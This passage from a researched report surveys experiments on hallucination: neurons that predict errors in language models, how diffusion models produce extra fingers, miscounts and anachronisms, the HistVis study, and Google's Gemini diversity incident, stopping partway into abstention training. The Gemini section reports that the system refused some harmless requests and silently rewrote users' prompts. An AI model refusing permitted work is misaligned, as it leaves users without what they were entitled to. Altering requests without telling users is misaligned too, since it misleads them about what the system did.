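Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026) re-tested this finding in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* and confirmed that such neurons can predict hallucinations in Gemma 3 4B and a medical version of it. Turning them off in Gemma 3 4B might have been expected to raise accuracy on trivia questions, but it lowered accuracy from 49.6% to 47.2%. Some of the drop may have come from the model declining to answer more often, which the researchers marked as wrong. Turning off random neurons also lowered accuracy,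 to 48.2%, so turning off the hallucination neurons lowered it by only about one percentage point more.

The choice of neurons was also partly arbitrary. Of the 22 that Cavus and colleagues selected in Gemma 3 4B, 19 behaved much like other neurons that their method did not select. The neurons are useful indicators, but it is misleading to call them the source of hallucinations.

### How much of the behaviour the circuits explain

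The evidence for the "can't answer" circuit comes from a handful of questions put to one model. Lindsey and colleagues say their method gives satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they try, and they chose their published examples from the successes. Their readable copy of the model is imperfect. It also takes the original's attention patterns as given, so they can't use it to explain why the model attended to one word rather than another.

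Steering also works better in some models than in others. In *SteeringSafety* (2025), a benchmark of several steering methods, attempts to reduce claims that couldn't be verified from a source hardly worked in Gemma 2 2B and the Qwen models, but improved accuracy in Llama 3.1 8B by about 50%.

Most of the models in these experiments are small, and many date from 2024. Brzezinka's result extends the steering evidence to a recent model, but one with only 12 billion parameters. The experiments also mostly test short answers from memory, whereas many current chatbots reason at length or search the web first, which gives them more chances to revise an answer. Only Anthropic can check whether Claude Fable 5.2 still has the circuit found in Claude 3.5 Haiku, because outsiders have no access to the model's internal numbers.

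## Experiments on how image generators produce impossible pictures

Researchers know exactly which pictures an image generator was trained on when they choose the training set themselves. If every hand in that set has five fingers and the generator draws one with six, it can't have copied that hand from a training picture.

### The score function

At each step of denoising, a diffusion model's estimate of the noise also indicates how to make the canvas more probable, meaning more like a training picture with that much noise mixed in. Mathematicians call this direction the score:

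score(x) = ∇ log p(x)

Here x is the noisy canvas, and p(x) is high where noisy training pictures are common and low where they are rare. The symbol ∇, the gradient, gives the direction in which log p(x) rises fastest and how steeply it rises. If b is the amount of noise in the canvas, then

score ≈ −(estimated noise) ÷ b

Subtracting some of the estimated noise therefore moves the canvas in the direction of the score. Nobody knows the right score for real pictures, so engineers instead train the network to estimate the noise they have mixed into training pictures. The estimate with the smallest average error also gives the right score.

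### Two clusters on a line

A simple example is a generator that produces single numbers and was trained on equal numbers of 1s and 2s. Suppose it has nearly finished denoising, with b at 0.05, and the canvas holds 1.49. The original is then about 55 times as likely to be 1 as 2, so the best estimate of it is 1.02. If the canvas holds 1.51, the odds reverse and the best estimate is 1.98. A change of 0.02 on the canvas therefore moves the score from about −189 to +189.

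Neural networks learn gradual changes more easily than sudden ones, so the network tends to learn a smoother version of this jump. The last column of the table is a made-up example.

| Number on the canvas | Exact best estimate of the original | A smoother estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1.40 | 1.00 | 1.08 |
| 1.45 | 1.00 | 1.22 |
| 1.49 | 1.02 | 1.44 |
| 1.50 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| 1.51 | 1.98 | 1.56 |
| 1.60 | 2.00 | 1.92 |

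From 1.45, the exact estimate leads straight to 1. The smoother estimate points only to 1.22, and near the midpoint it barely moves the number. If the steps run out before the number reaches 1 or 2, the output falls between them, where there are no training examples.

Aithal, Maini and colleagues (2024) named this effect mode interpolation in *Understanding Hallucinations in Diffusion Models through Mode Interpolation*. A mode is a cluster of training examples, and a model interpolates when it generates something between two modes that practically never occurs in the real data.

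### From numbers to shapes

Aithal and colleagues trained a diffusion model on 50,000 numbers from three narrow clusters around 1, 2 and 3. The model then generated 100 million numbers, some of which fell in the gaps between the clusters. Fewer fell there when the model had more training examples or took more denoising steps. When the researchers moved the third cluster from 3 to 4, fewer numbers fell in the wider gap.

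Aithal and colleagues' second experiment used 25 clusters of points in a square grid. The stray points lay between neighbouring clusters in the same row or column, not between diagonal neighbours. The team gives the rates for both experiments only as graphs, but Sobieski, Tivnan and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment in *Local Intrinsic Dimension Unveils Hallucinations in Diffusion Models* and counted 20.2% of the points as stray. They counted a point as stray if it was more than three standard deviations from the nearest cluster, which would include about 1% of genuine points.

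Researchers can calculate the exact score for data this simple. When Aithal and colleagues replaced the network's estimate with it, the stray points disappeared. This is their best evidence, because they changed nothing else.

The third experiment used small black-and-white pictures with three columns. The first column could contain a triangle, the second a square and the third a pentagon, each with a 50% probability. No training picture had two shapes of the same kind, but about 5% of the generated pictures did.

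Aithal and colleagues argue that the interpolation behind pictures with two squares happens in the network's internal numbers. The pictures themselves aren't blends of two training pictures in the way that 1.5 is a blend of 1 and 2. When the researchers mapped the internal numbers in two dimensions, the pictures with two squares lay between those with a square at the top and those with a square at the bottom. This is weaker evidence than the test with the exact score, since reducing so many numbers to two dimensions can distort distances.

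Other experiments with such pictures found error rates above and below 5%. Sobieski and colleagues found errors in 25.8% of generated shape pictures. *Counting Hallucinations in Diffusion Models* (Fu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) reports wrong counts in 0.6% to 3.8% of pictures, depending on the denoising procedure. Fu and colleagues trained on 30,000 pictures and Aithal and colleagues on 5,000, which may explain part of the difference between their results.

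### Does this explain extra fingers?

In their fourth experiment, Aithal and colleagues trained a model on 5,000 photographs of hands against a white background. Some of the generated hands were missing fingers, and others had six to eight. In a selection that the researchers labelled, 88 hands had five fingers and 40 (31%) did not. Sobieski and colleagues found a similar error rate, 29.3%, with another model trained on photographs from the same collection.

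In this experiment, the model got many hands wrong even though every hand was in plain view. This counts against a popular explanation that generators draw hands badly because hands in ordinary photographs are small or half hidden.

The experiment with hands is much weaker evidence that interpolation is the cause. All the training hands had five fingers, so the network couldn't have been interpolating between clusters of four-fingered and six-fingered hands. By analogy with the squares, a sixth finger could come from blending two hands that have a finger in slightly different places. But Aithal and colleagues didn't map the network's internal numbers for hands, and they couldn't repeat the test with the exact score, because nobody knows it for photographs. They call interpolation a "potential hypothesis" for the extra fingers of large generators.

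### A filter for bad samples

At any step, the software can subtract all the estimated noise at once to get a prediction of the final picture. Aithal and colleagues noticed that this prediction soon settles down for good samples but keeps changing for bad ones. They measured the change by averaging over a range of steps:

instability = average of (prediction at each step − mean prediction)²

A filter then discards every sample whose instability is above some limit.

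| Experiment | Bad samples caught | Good samples kept |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers in three clusters | 95% | 98% |
| Points in a grid | 96% | 95% |
| Shapes | 95% | 95% |
| Hands | 80% | 81% |

If 31 of 100 generated hands are wrong, the filter removes 25 of them but also 13 good ones. About 62 hands remain, 6 of them wrong, so the error rate falls from 31% to about 10%. To achieve this, the researchers had to find a suitable range of steps for each kind of data, and that range differed greatly between numbers and shapes.

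An unstable prediction could have causes other than interpolation, so the filter's success with hands does not prove that interpolation is related to real-world hallucination, though Aithal and colleagues say it does.

The filter also helped when models learned from the output of earlier models, which may happen by accident when generated pictures spread online. Without the filter, the share of stray points grew with each generation, and after 20 generations the 25 clusters had almost merged into one.

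### Samples that get stuck halfway

In *Why DDIM Hallucinates More Than DDPM*, Ashiq, Arora and colleagues (2026) argue that smoothing is not the only cause. They compare two ways of running the same trained network. DDPM, the classic procedure, adds a little fresh noise after each subtraction. DDIM, a popular faster one, adds none and can skip steps.

They prove that DDIM can stall between two clusters even with the exact score. The table of estimates above shows how. At exactly 1.50, the best estimate is also 1.50, so the number doesn't move. Just beside the midpoint, the number does move, but the steps may run out before it gets far enough. With DDPM, the fresh noise pushes the number away from the midpoint.

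The experimental results are consistent with the proof. With the same trained network and 100,000 samples, DDIM left many more points between the clusters of a 25-cluster grid than DDPM did. The difference remained when DDIM took many small steps, so skipped steps didn't explain it. Adding a few DDPM steps at the end reduced the share of points between clusters.

Smoothing probably still matters. Ashiq and colleagues note that, under mild conditions, the two procedures produce the same distribution of outputs when they use the exact score. Hardly any real data lie in the gap, so DDIM with the exact score and fine enough steps should leave hardly any outputs there. For a high rate of such outputs, something has to bring many samples close to the midpoint, and the smoothed score is the obvious candidate.

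Fu and colleagues trained a model on 5,050 photographs of five-fingered hands, then tested both kinds of procedure. They separated hands too deformed for their fingers to be counted from clear hands with the wrong number of fingers. The last column is calculated from the other two.

| Procedure | Too deformed to count | Wrong number of fingers | Wrong number, as a share of countable hands |
|---|---|---|---|
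| DDIM, 25 steps | 18.1% | 13.0% | 15.8% |
| DDIM, 100 steps | 10.6% | 14.6% | 16.3% |
| DDPM, 1,000 steps | 2.4% | 10.8% | 11.0% |

They conclude that taking more steps with the faster procedures tends to make finger counts worse. The last column suggests that extra steps mainly make more hands clear enough to count, and that about one in six of these hands has the wrong number of fingers however many steps are taken. DDPM did better on both measures, but it took ten times as many steps. Fresh noise doesn't solve the problem, since even DDPM got one countable hand in nine wrong.

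Fu and colleagues reduced the errors further by training the model to produce each hand together with its silhouette. In the best case, wrong finger counts fell from 16.0% to 9.7%. A silhouette is a much simpler picture, so the model can presumably separate the five fingers more easily in it.

### Too many ways to vary

Sobieski and colleagues offer another explanation, which they regard as complementary to interpolation. They suggest that a model hallucinates when it treats a fixed feature as one that can vary. For example, the fingers of a real hand can bend or spread, but their number stays the same. They measure this with the local intrinsic dimension, which is roughly the number of independent ways a picture could change slightly and still be something the model would produce.

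On 128 generated hands, this measure separated good hands from bad ones better than Aithal and colleagues' filter did, even when the filter used the best range of steps. The researchers then altered the last part of denoising to lower the measure. The share of bad hands fell from 29.3% to 9.0%, and errors in small pictures of faces fell from 8.2% to 4.2%.

The method was less successful with Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL), a large open generator from 2023. Sobieski and colleagues tested it on 64 pictures from one prompt, chosen because it often produced bad hands, and the error rate fell from 77.1% to 53.1%. They found no single setting that worked for every kind of error. In a varied collection of pictures, a high value may mean a sixth finger or just an elaborate background.

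Other researchers have tried to correct the score directly. *Laplacian Score Sharpening for Mitigating Hallucination in Diffusion Models* (2025) proposes sharpening it between clusters, and *Score-Control for Hallucination Reduction in Diffusion Models* (2026) modifies it so that fewer samples end up where real data are rare. *Risk Decomposition for Hallucination-Aware Video Sampling* (2026) applies the idea of mode interpolation to video. *RODS* (2025), which intervenes when denoising becomes unstable, found that bad samples often go wrong midway through denoising.

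*Mitigating Diffusion Model Hallucinations with Dynamic Guidance* (2025) instead pushes each sample towards whichever class of training example it most resembles. In Sobieski and colleagues' comparison, this cut the error rate on the grid from 20.2% to 11.1% but barely changed it for hands (29.3% before, 29.7% after). The method helps only if the classes differ in the feature the generator gets wrong, and the training hands all have five fingers. The paper also points out that not every interpolation is a hallucination, since people often want a generator to combine things that never appeared together in its training pictures.

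### Garbled lettering

Generated signs and book covers often contain well-formed letters in a meaningless order. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Text Hallucination of Diffusion Models via Local Generation Bias*, reproduced this with pictures of brackets. Each picture showed a row of 8 or 16 brackets, with even numbers of both left and right brackets.

The model quickly learned to draw clear brackets, but about half of its rows broke the rule, as many as random choice would produce. With 16 brackets, the error rate stayed at that level until the end of training. With 8, the model eventually memorised many of the training pictures, and 25% of its rows were still wrong.

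A second test used four handwritten digits in a square, where the top two had to add up to the same total as the bottom two. The training set left out 200 of the 670 valid combinations. A diffusion model built on a transformer, the design behind most chatbots, followed the rule about 90% of the time. One built on an older design, the U-Net, followed it 20.6% of the time. But less than 0.5% of the pictures from either model showed a valid combination that was missing from the training set, so the transformer had memorised sums instead of learning to add.

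Lu and colleagues then measured what share of the network's estimate for one digit depended on the patch of canvas around that digit. In the U-Net, the share stayed above 75% throughout training. The U-Net drew each digit almost independently of the others, although its design allowed it to use the whole picture. In the transformer, the share fell at about the time the model began to memorise.

These rules are harder than spelling because one bracket in a valid row doesn't help predict any other, whereas in English a Q makes a U very likely. A generator can therefore learn some spelling from neighbouring letters. It should have the most trouble with long or rare words and with scripts that have thousands of characters, and the inscription on the Liyang gravestone may be an example. Drawing each part separately might also contribute to hands with too many fingers, where each finger can still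 look right.

### Counts and relations in prompts

Image generators commonly make pictures that are possible but don't match the request, such as seven apples on a table when the user asked for nine. Jeong, Uselis and colleagues (2026) report in *When Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generate Multiple Objects?* that generators often score above 80% on requests for one object but below 50% on requests for several.

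To find out why image generators draw the wrong number of objects, researchers trained small diffusion models on computer-made scenes of spheres and cubes. One possible cause is that captions mention small numbers much more often than large ones. Evening out how often each number appeared made less difference than reducing how much was in the scene. The models learned to count when trained on enough pictures, but counting was the hardest task when they had few.

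The researchers also left certain combinations out of the training data, which might include red spheres and groups of seven, for example, but never seven red spheres. The more combinations they left out, the worse the models did on the missing ones. New combinations of colours were easiest, followed by colour with number, then colour with position.

Wadhwa, Vatsa and colleagues (2026), in *NumBench*, suggest that objects get lost because they compete for space. If a picture has room for M separate objects and n objects land in random places, some will merge:

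expected number lost ≈ n(n − 1) ÷ 2M

With 100 places, 10 objects lose about 0.4 of an object to merging on average. The exact version of the formula gives a loss of more than 10 for 50 objects. Asking for a regular grid should help because it keeps objects apart, and prompts that asked for one scored 0.45, against 0.31 and 0.32 for two other kinds of layout. But the formula can't explain why generators sometimes draw too many objects, and Wadhwa and colleagues don't claim to have shown that merging is the only cause of counting errors.

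*Text-to-Image Diffusion Models Cannot Count, and Prompt Refinement Cannot Help* (2025) reports that rewording the request does not solve the problem of image generators drawing the wrong number of objects. People counted the objects for the study.

Many generators let users or developers set how strongly the prompt steers the picture (the w in classifier-free guidance). Strong guidance can't explain the bad hands from Aithal and colleagues' model, which took no prompt. The experiments on hands don't rule out that it could make hands worse in a commercial generator.

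### How often larger generators get it wrong

In *Anatomically Plausible Human Image Generation via Synthetic Localized Preferences*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2026) gave two open generators 500 demanding prompts about people, including gestures and hands touching objects. SDXL made anatomical errors in 87.3% of its pictures, and the newer FLUX.1-dev in 41.7%. Gemini 3 Pro judged the pictures and agreed with people 82% of the time.

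Li and colleagues then trained both generators on more than 10,000 pairs, each with a good picture and a copy with one damaged body part. The error rates fell to 76.4% and 28.9%. Training can evidently reduce these errors without changing how the generator removes noise.

In Hu, Zhao and colleagues' *When Composition Doesn't Add Up* (2026), participants were even harder to satisfy. They examined 600 complex pictures from Midjourney, Imagen and FLUX. Most participants found no defect in 136 of the roughly 300 pictures of objects and scenes (about 45%), but in only 18 of the roughly 300 pictures of people and hands (about 6%). Defects included an artificial, computer-generated look, and many of the rejected pictures therefore showed nothing impossible.

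*ArtifactLens* (2026) compares five collections of faulty pictures. Hand faults are the most common label in each, with a share of 24% to 63%.

NumBench gives a correct count a score of 1 and subtracts any error as a fraction of the requested number, so 10 objects instead of 20 would score about 0.5. The open model FLUX.2 scored 0.56 on requests for up to 25 objects of one kind, 0.37 for 26 to 50, and 0.08 for 76 to 100. This was hardly better than SDXL's 0.55, 0.36 and 0.08. None of the five commercial systems, which included Gemini, Midjourney and Grok, scored above 0.16 for 76 to 100 objects. The pictures from OpenAI's system date from early 2025.

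All these scores are probably somewhat too low, because programs did the counting and they miss objects in crowded pictures. In *Same Layout, Different Count* (2026), people recounted the objects in pictures from Qwen-Image, a large recent generator. The counting program was exactly right for only 55% of the pictures and counted 2.5 objects too few on average. Even people disagree about very crowded pictures, so the NumBench scores above 50 objects show little more than that the generators got the number badly wrong.

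### Generators that work token by token

*Image Generation Models* (2026), a technical history, says that generators which predict a picture token by token handle context well, but that the computation they need rises with the square of the number of tokens.

Mode interpolation shouldn't affect token generators in the same way, because they have to pick each token from a fixed list, whereas a diffusion model can leave an image halfway between two clusters. A token generator could still draw six fingers for the same reason that a chatbot invents a widow for a general. After five fingers, another finger may be a likely continuation, and once the generator has drawn part of it, it draws the rest.

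Lettering might be easier because each new token depends on those already there, but that wouldn't necessarily help with the bracket test. The first 15 brackets in a row can be anything, and only the last depends on all the others, so the generator would still have to learn the rule.

The available comparisons can't confirm any of this. *Demystifying Numerosity in Diffusion Models* (2025) gives the same counting test to several generators, including the diffusion model FLUX.1 and the token-based SimpleAR. But these models also differ in size and training pictures, so a difference in their scores wouldn't show that the method of generation caused it. A fair test would train one model of each kind on the same pictures of shapes or hands.

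The distinction may also matter less in future. *D-AR* (2025) describes a hybrid generator that predicts tokens one after another and then turns them into a picture by diffusion. It could both pick a wrong token and produce a picture that falls between two clusters.

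## Tests of how accurately image generators show the past

An anachronism in a generated picture can be harder to notice than a hand with six fingers, because every object may be well drawn. Viewers have to know when people first used an object to recognize that it is out of place.

### Everyday life in ten periods

De Rosa Palmini and Cetinić (2025), in *Synthetic History*, looked for anachronisms in HistVis, a set of 30,000 pictures they generated with three open diffusion models: SDXL, Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.1 Schnell. Every prompt had the form "A person [activity] in the [time period]". They chose 100 activities they considered timeless, such as cooking dinner, praying and listening to music, so that differences between periods would come from the date alone. The ten periods were the 17th to 21st centuries and five decades between the 1910s and the 1990s. Each model generated ten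 pictures for every combination of activity and period.

No list exists of everything that could be out of place in 1,000 such scenes, so the researchers had a language model, GPT-4o, read each request and suggest modern things that might wrongly appear, about nine per request. For each suggestion, GPT-4o also wrote a yes-or-no question, such as whether the person listening to music in the 18th century was using headphones or a smartphone. Three models that can interpret pictures (GPT-4o, Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5 VL) answered the questions for every picture, and the majority answer was used.

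Stable Diffusion 3 did worst. According to the vote, at least one anachronism appeared in 15% of its pictures of the 17th and 18th centuries, 20% for the 19th century and 25% for the 1930s, but only 10% for the 1990s. FLUX.1's rate was 12% to 13% for each century, while that of SDXL, the oldest of the three, was mostly about 5% or less. The anachronisms included headphones in the 18th century, a vacuum cleaner in the 19th, a laptop in the 1930s and a smartphone in the 1950s.

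To check the method, De Rosa Palmini and Cetinić showed people 1,800 of Stable Diffusion 3's pictures. They used control questions to remove careless participants, which left 2,040 of the 5,400 answers. The vote agreed with the majority of people 75% of the time, slightly more often than GPT-4o alone (72%).

People's agreement with the vote is weaker evidence of its accuracy than it seems, because the vote found no anachronism in most pictures. If people flagged about as many pictures as the vote did, roughly one in six, a checker that never flagged anything would have agreed with them about 83% of the time. The true rate for Stable Diffusion 3 could therefore be well above or below the published one. The three vision models reliably recognised objects like smartphones and disagreed mainly about clothing and backgrounds, so the evidence for anachronistic headphones is stronger than the evidence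 for the percentages.

Even people can find it hard to judge whether an object fits its period. A telephone in a 1910s kitchen, for example, could be right in one country and wrong in another. *AnachroBench* (2026), a test built on photographs from 1870 to 1929, avoids most such disputes by using only objects invented or widely adopted after 1930. It therefore misses subtler mistakes that only an expert might catch.

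### When the activity outweighs the date

De Rosa Palmini and Cetinić also calculated how often each anachronism appeared when GPT-4o had suggested it. Modern clothing was the most common anachronism overall, but in Stable Diffusion 3's pictures of the 17th century it appeared in only about 3% of the cases where GPT-4o had suggested it. In that set of pictures, modern ironing equipment appeared every time GPT-4o had suggested it.

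They conclude that the models rely more on the activity than on the date. This is plausible, because most photographs of people ironing or listening to music are recent. It would also resemble how two chatbots answered Sand's question about the diary with the battle of Saipan. Mode interpolation seems a less natural explanation, because the headphones are well formed.

Some of the requests, however, seem to suggest a modern object. "A person communicating using a device in the 19th century" could produce a picture of a telegraph, but people now use "device" mostly for phones and computers. More detailed requests might produce fewer anachronisms. The researchers could have tested their explanation directly by adding period details to a request for the same activity and checking whether the headphones disappeared. They changed the requests only to vary the style of the pictures.

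### A default look for each era

None of the requests specified a style, but the models usually produced the same one for a given period. The researchers trained a program to sort the pictures into drawings, engravings, illustrations, paintings, photographs and black-and-white photographs. It correctly classified about 89% of works of art that were not in its training data. The table gives the most common style and its share of the pictures.

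| Period | Stable Diffusion 3 | FLUX.1 | SDXL | SDXL, asked for photorealism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17th century | Painting, 86% | Painting, 88% | Engraving, 93% | Engraving, 83% |
| 19th century | Painting, 64% | Painting, 58% | Engraving, 61% | Engraving, 51% |
| 1910s | Black-and-white photo, 82% | Black-and-white photo, 75% | Black-and-white photo, 73% | Painting, 78% |
| 1930s | Black-and-white photo, 79% | Black-and-white photo, 77% | Black-and-white photo, 73% | Painting, 51% |
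| 1990s | Photo, 96% | Photo, 95% | Illustration, 50% | Illustration, 56% |

For the last column, the researchers asked SDXL for "a photorealistic image" and told it to avoid black and white. These instructions helped little. Most pictures of the 17th century were still engravings, and for the 1910s and 1930s SDXL mostly switched from black-and-white photographs to paintings. Newer generators may follow such instructions better.

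These styles are not hallucinations. A painting is a sensible way to show the 17th century, before photography existed, and De Rosa Palmini and Cetinić agree that the styles introduce no factual errors. But they object that the styles reinforce fixed ideas of what the past looked like. A black-and-white default may also make an invented scene easier to mistake for a historical record, and most of the fake camp photographs in Possin's sample were black and white.

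SDXL may have had so few anachronisms partly because engravings show less detail, which makes modern objects harder for a vision model to spot. The check with human judges covered only Stable Diffusion 3, so it can't show whether this is so.

### Who appears in the pictures

HistVis also compares the gender and race of the people in the pictures with what is historically plausible. For example, FLUX.1 drew more men cooking than expected. All three models generally drew too many white people, though less so in pictures of the 21st century.

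This is the weakest part of the study, because the "expected" shares are GPT-4o's estimates. The researchers could check them against real statistics only for education, farming and work, and only by gender and continent, not by race. In those checks, the estimates were off by 4.6 percentage points on average. No comparable figures exist for who danced at festivals or lit candles in the 17th century. De Rosa Palmini and Cetinić call the estimates a coarse starting point, not a substitute for historical records.

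The estimates are also worldwide averages, while a picture shows one place. A picture of a 17th-century Dutch cook can be accurate even though most of the world's cooks lived elsewhere. At most, comparing the pictures with the estimates can show that a model draws the same kind of person too often.

### Gemini's German soldiers

The best-known historical errors by an image generator had a different cause. In February 2024, users asked Gemini for pictures of a German soldier in 1943 and of the American founding fathers. Michigan Public's *Google CEO Pichai says Gemini's AI image results "offended our users"* reports that the results included a dark-skinned soldier and black founders. Google stopped Gemini from making pictures of people about three weeks after launching the feature.

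In *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, Google senior vice president Raghavan (2024) explained that the company had tuned Gemini to show a range of people, so that someone who asked for football players would not get only one ethnicity. But the tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". Gemini had also become far more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless requests.

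Raghavan did not say how the tuning worked. According to Ars Technica's *Google's hidden AI diversity prompts lead to outcry over historically inaccurate images* (2024), Gemini seemed to add terms such as "South Asian" or "non-binary" to a request before passing it to the image generator. Part of the evidence was a user's claim to have got Gemini to describe its own instructions, but this is weak because chatbots can make up such descriptions. OpenAI's introduction of similar hidden additions for its generator DALL-E 2 in July 2022 is stronger evidence. Platformer's *Google hits pause on Gemini's people pictures* presents the rewriting as fact, and its author had earlier noticed ChatGPT editing his requests in the same way.

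If these accounts are right, the image generator roughly followed its instructions. The user asked for a German soldier, but the generator received a request for, say, a South Asian one. Google could exempt historical subjects from its rule, as Ars Technica suggested, without retraining the generator. There is no such rule to remove for the headphones in the HistVis images. Nobody added headphones to those requests, so they must have come from what the models had learned.

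### A controlled test of diversity instructions

In *The Factuality Tax of Diversity-Intervened Text-to-Image Generation*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2024) measured how asking for diversity affects the accuracy of historical images. They asked DALL-E 3 and Stable Diffusion 2 for pictures of people who took part in real historical events, with and without phrases such as "from diverse gender / racial groups". They could not include Gemini because Google had switched off its feature for generating pictures of people.

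A face-classification program then identified which of seven racial groups appeared in each picture, and the researchers compared the result with information from Wikipedia. The score is the share of the seven groups that the picture correctly included or left out. The table shows DALL-E 3's scores with each of the two phrases the researchers tried.

| Request to DALL-E 3 | First phrase | Second phrase |
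|---|---|---|
| No diversity phrase | 64.9% | 64.9% |
| Diversity phrase added | 56.6% | 56.4% |
| Diversity phrase, with reasoning first | 64.8% | 62.9% |
| Diversity phrase, with facts from Wikipedia | 68.6% | 69.5% |

The phrases lowered accuracy by about eight points, but DALL-E 3 already got more than a third of the groups wrong without them. Some of those errors may come from OpenAI's hidden instructions, which also encourage diversity, according to Ars Technica. Those instructions can't be the main reason, because Stable Diffusion 2, which the researchers ran themselves, scored a similar 63.7% without the phrases. A rule like Google's can therefore make pictures less accurate, but removing it leaves many errors that the model learned from its training pictures. Some of the other errors counted in the test are presumably mistakes by the face classifier.

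When a language model first reasoned about who was present, DALL-E 3's pictures regained most or all of the lost accuracy. Giving the language model passages from Wikipedia raised accuracy above the original level, but this method had an advantage because the researchers also used Wikipedia to decide which answers were right.

### Accuracy and diversity

Conservative commentators saw the Gemini pictures as evidence that Google was biased against white people, whom Gemini had often refused to draw. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told employees that some responses had "shown bias" and were unacceptable. An article from the Australian Academy of the Humanities, *Black Nazis, Asian Vikings & the white paranoia that haunts generative AI*, describes the accusations as part of a wider culture war against diversity programmes in technology companies.

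Others objected to the pictures for nearly the opposite reason. Ars Technica quotes The Verge's argument that some of the pictures in effect erased the history of racial and gender discrimination. Showing an army that enforced a racist ideology as racially diverse, for example, can obscure that racism. Gilliard (2024), in *The Deeper Problem With Google’s Racially Diverse Nazis*, asks whether there is a right way to generate fake pictures of Nazis.

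There were also reasonable arguments for Google's aim. Large picture collections show mostly white people, and most of the doctors in them are men, so a generator that simply follows them will repeat those patterns. Platformer adds that when a chatbot has users all over the world, it is seldom clear what kind of person a user expects to see, and showing several kinds makes it more likely that one will suit.

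These positions conflict less than they seem to. Google agreed with its critics that the pictures of a 1943 soldier were wrong, and few of the critics' arguments apply to a request for somebody walking a dog. The difficult requests are in between. "A person working in the 18th century" has many accurate answers, so a generator that always draws a European man is misleading even if each picture is plausible. De Rosa Palmini and Cetinić argue that neither strict accuracy nor unlimited diversity is enough, and cite research suggesting that people accept diversity more readily when a system is open about it. If Gemini had shown users the words it added to their prompts, they could have deleted any they didn't want, such as "South Asian".

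### How newer tests score maps, buildings and scenes

The models in HistVis date from 2023 and 2024. Newer tests cover more recent generators but measure different things, so they do not show whether the rate of anachronisms has fallen.

In *TempViz*, Holtermann, Krebs and Lauscher (2026) gave five open models requests that depended on a date, such as a map of Europe in 1938 or the Berlin Wall on 23 October 1983. Two people judged 500 of the pictures. No model handled the date correctly in more than 75% of cases in any category, and for historical maps the figure was as low as 15%. These percentages are rough, because the pictures were spread evenly over five models and five categories, leaving only about 20 for each combination. The low score for maps still makes sense, because one wrong border makes a map wrong, while an Impressionist painting can vary a great deal. Holtermann and colleagues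 left out pictures of people. They also tried several automatic methods of judging the pictures and found none reliable, which is another reason for caution about HistVis.

*ToolArtist* (Zhao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports results for commercial generators on 732 requests about life in 244 countries and regions. One request describes a man collecting resin from dragon's blood trees on the island of Socotra in 1955. The test compares each picture with a checklist, which for Socotra includes traditional tools, suitable clothing, goats and limestone mountains. On average, Google's Nano Banana Pro satisfied 28.6% of the items, the earlier Nano Banana 29.7%, and a version of SDXL 10.6%.

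Pictures can lose points for what they leave out, so this result does not mean that 70% of what Nano Banana Pro drew was false. For example, a picture without goats loses a point even if everything in it is correct, although the request mentions only the distant cries of sheep. The scores show that newer generators know more about particular places and periods, but they do not measure how often the generators add things from the wrong period, such as a smartphone.

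*KnowVis* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested ten image generators on general knowledge, including history. Google's Nano Banana 2 did best, while Midjourney V7 made attractive pictures but scored poorly on knowledge. The generators usually drew the right things but had more trouble with labels and with how those things relate to each other, which suggests that diagrams and documents are harder for them than scenes.

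### Reasoning or searching before drawing

Many newer systems can write out their reasoning or search the web before generating an image. This might prevent anachronisms, since a language model that can suggest headphones as a likely mistake could also prompt the generator to leave them out.

Reasoning alone has had mixed results. Zhao and colleagues report scores for BAGEL, an open model that handles both text and pictures. When it reasoned first, its score on a general test of world knowledge rose from 0.52 to 0.70 out of 1. Its score on the checklists for particular places rose only from 10.5% to 12.1%, and for Africa it fell. Reasoning can help a model use the information it has, but it helps little when the model has no information about a place such as Socotra.

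Supplying the facts helps more. Yu and colleagues rewrote 240 requests to describe what a correct picture should contain, and the share of pictures that passed every required check rose from 27.1% to 40.8%. Where the original request had only implied the fact, the share rose from 33% to 67%. So some failures came from knowledge that the generators lacked or did not apply, but most pictures still failed at least one check with the rewritten requests. Those requests were also more direct, which may account for part of the gain.

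Zhao and colleagues built their own system, ToolArtist, by training the open model Emu3.5 to reason, search for text and pictures, and then draw. Its checklist score rose from 13.2% to 22.1%. It is unclear how much of the gain came from searching, because the training also taught the model to draw from better descriptions. Another open model, Qwen-Image, scored 21.8% without any search, while a system that combined a search program with a Qwen image model scored 13.7%. The two may have used different versions of the model, but the result suggests that searching doesn't always help.

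Image generators that search the web for reference pictures can still make mistakes because the search can return the wrong picture. Li, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Image Generation in the Wild*, tested this with 500 requests about things that had just appeared in the news, such as a football club's new kit. Nano Banana Pro alone scored 26.1 out of 100. The score rose to 47.6 when a program built on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra searched for reference pictures first, although it found a correct one for only 51.5% of the requests. A much smaller model was trained to identify the thing from text, then look for pictures and compare them. It found a correct picture for 67.2% of the requests and raised the score to 58.9.

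These subjects were new rather than historical, and a famous building from 1900 has a more settled record than last week's football kit. Obscure history may be closer to the news, because few pictures of it are available and many similar ones could be mistaken for them. For instance, a search for a demolished station might return pictures of the station that replaced it.

An image generator needs text as well as pictures to fulfil some requests. *Search Beyond What Can Be Taught* (2026), which analyses 20,840 requests to a commercial image generator, gives the example of a timeline of Chinese dynasties with dates and founders. A photograph of a palace would not supply those details. For a picture of an 18th-century concert, a generator might need both a written account of what people used and an image from the period showing what it looked like.

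The reference pictures also need context. When Zhao and colleagues removed the summaries of the web pages where their system had found its pictures, its general knowledge score fell from 0.79 to 0.61. Such a summary might be the only sign that a supposed photograph from 1944 is itself AI-generated.

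## Trials of ways to make chatbots invent less

An image generator usually draws something even when it finds no reference picture, but a chatbot can say that it found nothing. Many methods of reducing invention in text therefore try to make chatbots decline to answer when they would otherwise make something up. Developers can reward the model for declining during training, let it search for evidence, compare several of its answers to the same question, or check what it has written. These methods usually take more time or money, or cause the chatbot to give fewer correct answers.

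### Training a model to abstain

In the most common kind of reward training, a model writes several answers to the same question, and training then makes the answers that score above the group's average more likely. If a right answer scores 1 and anything else scores −1, saying "I don't know" scores no higher than inventing a date.

Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*, changed one number in this scheme, so that an abstention earned 0. The average reward for a group of answers is then

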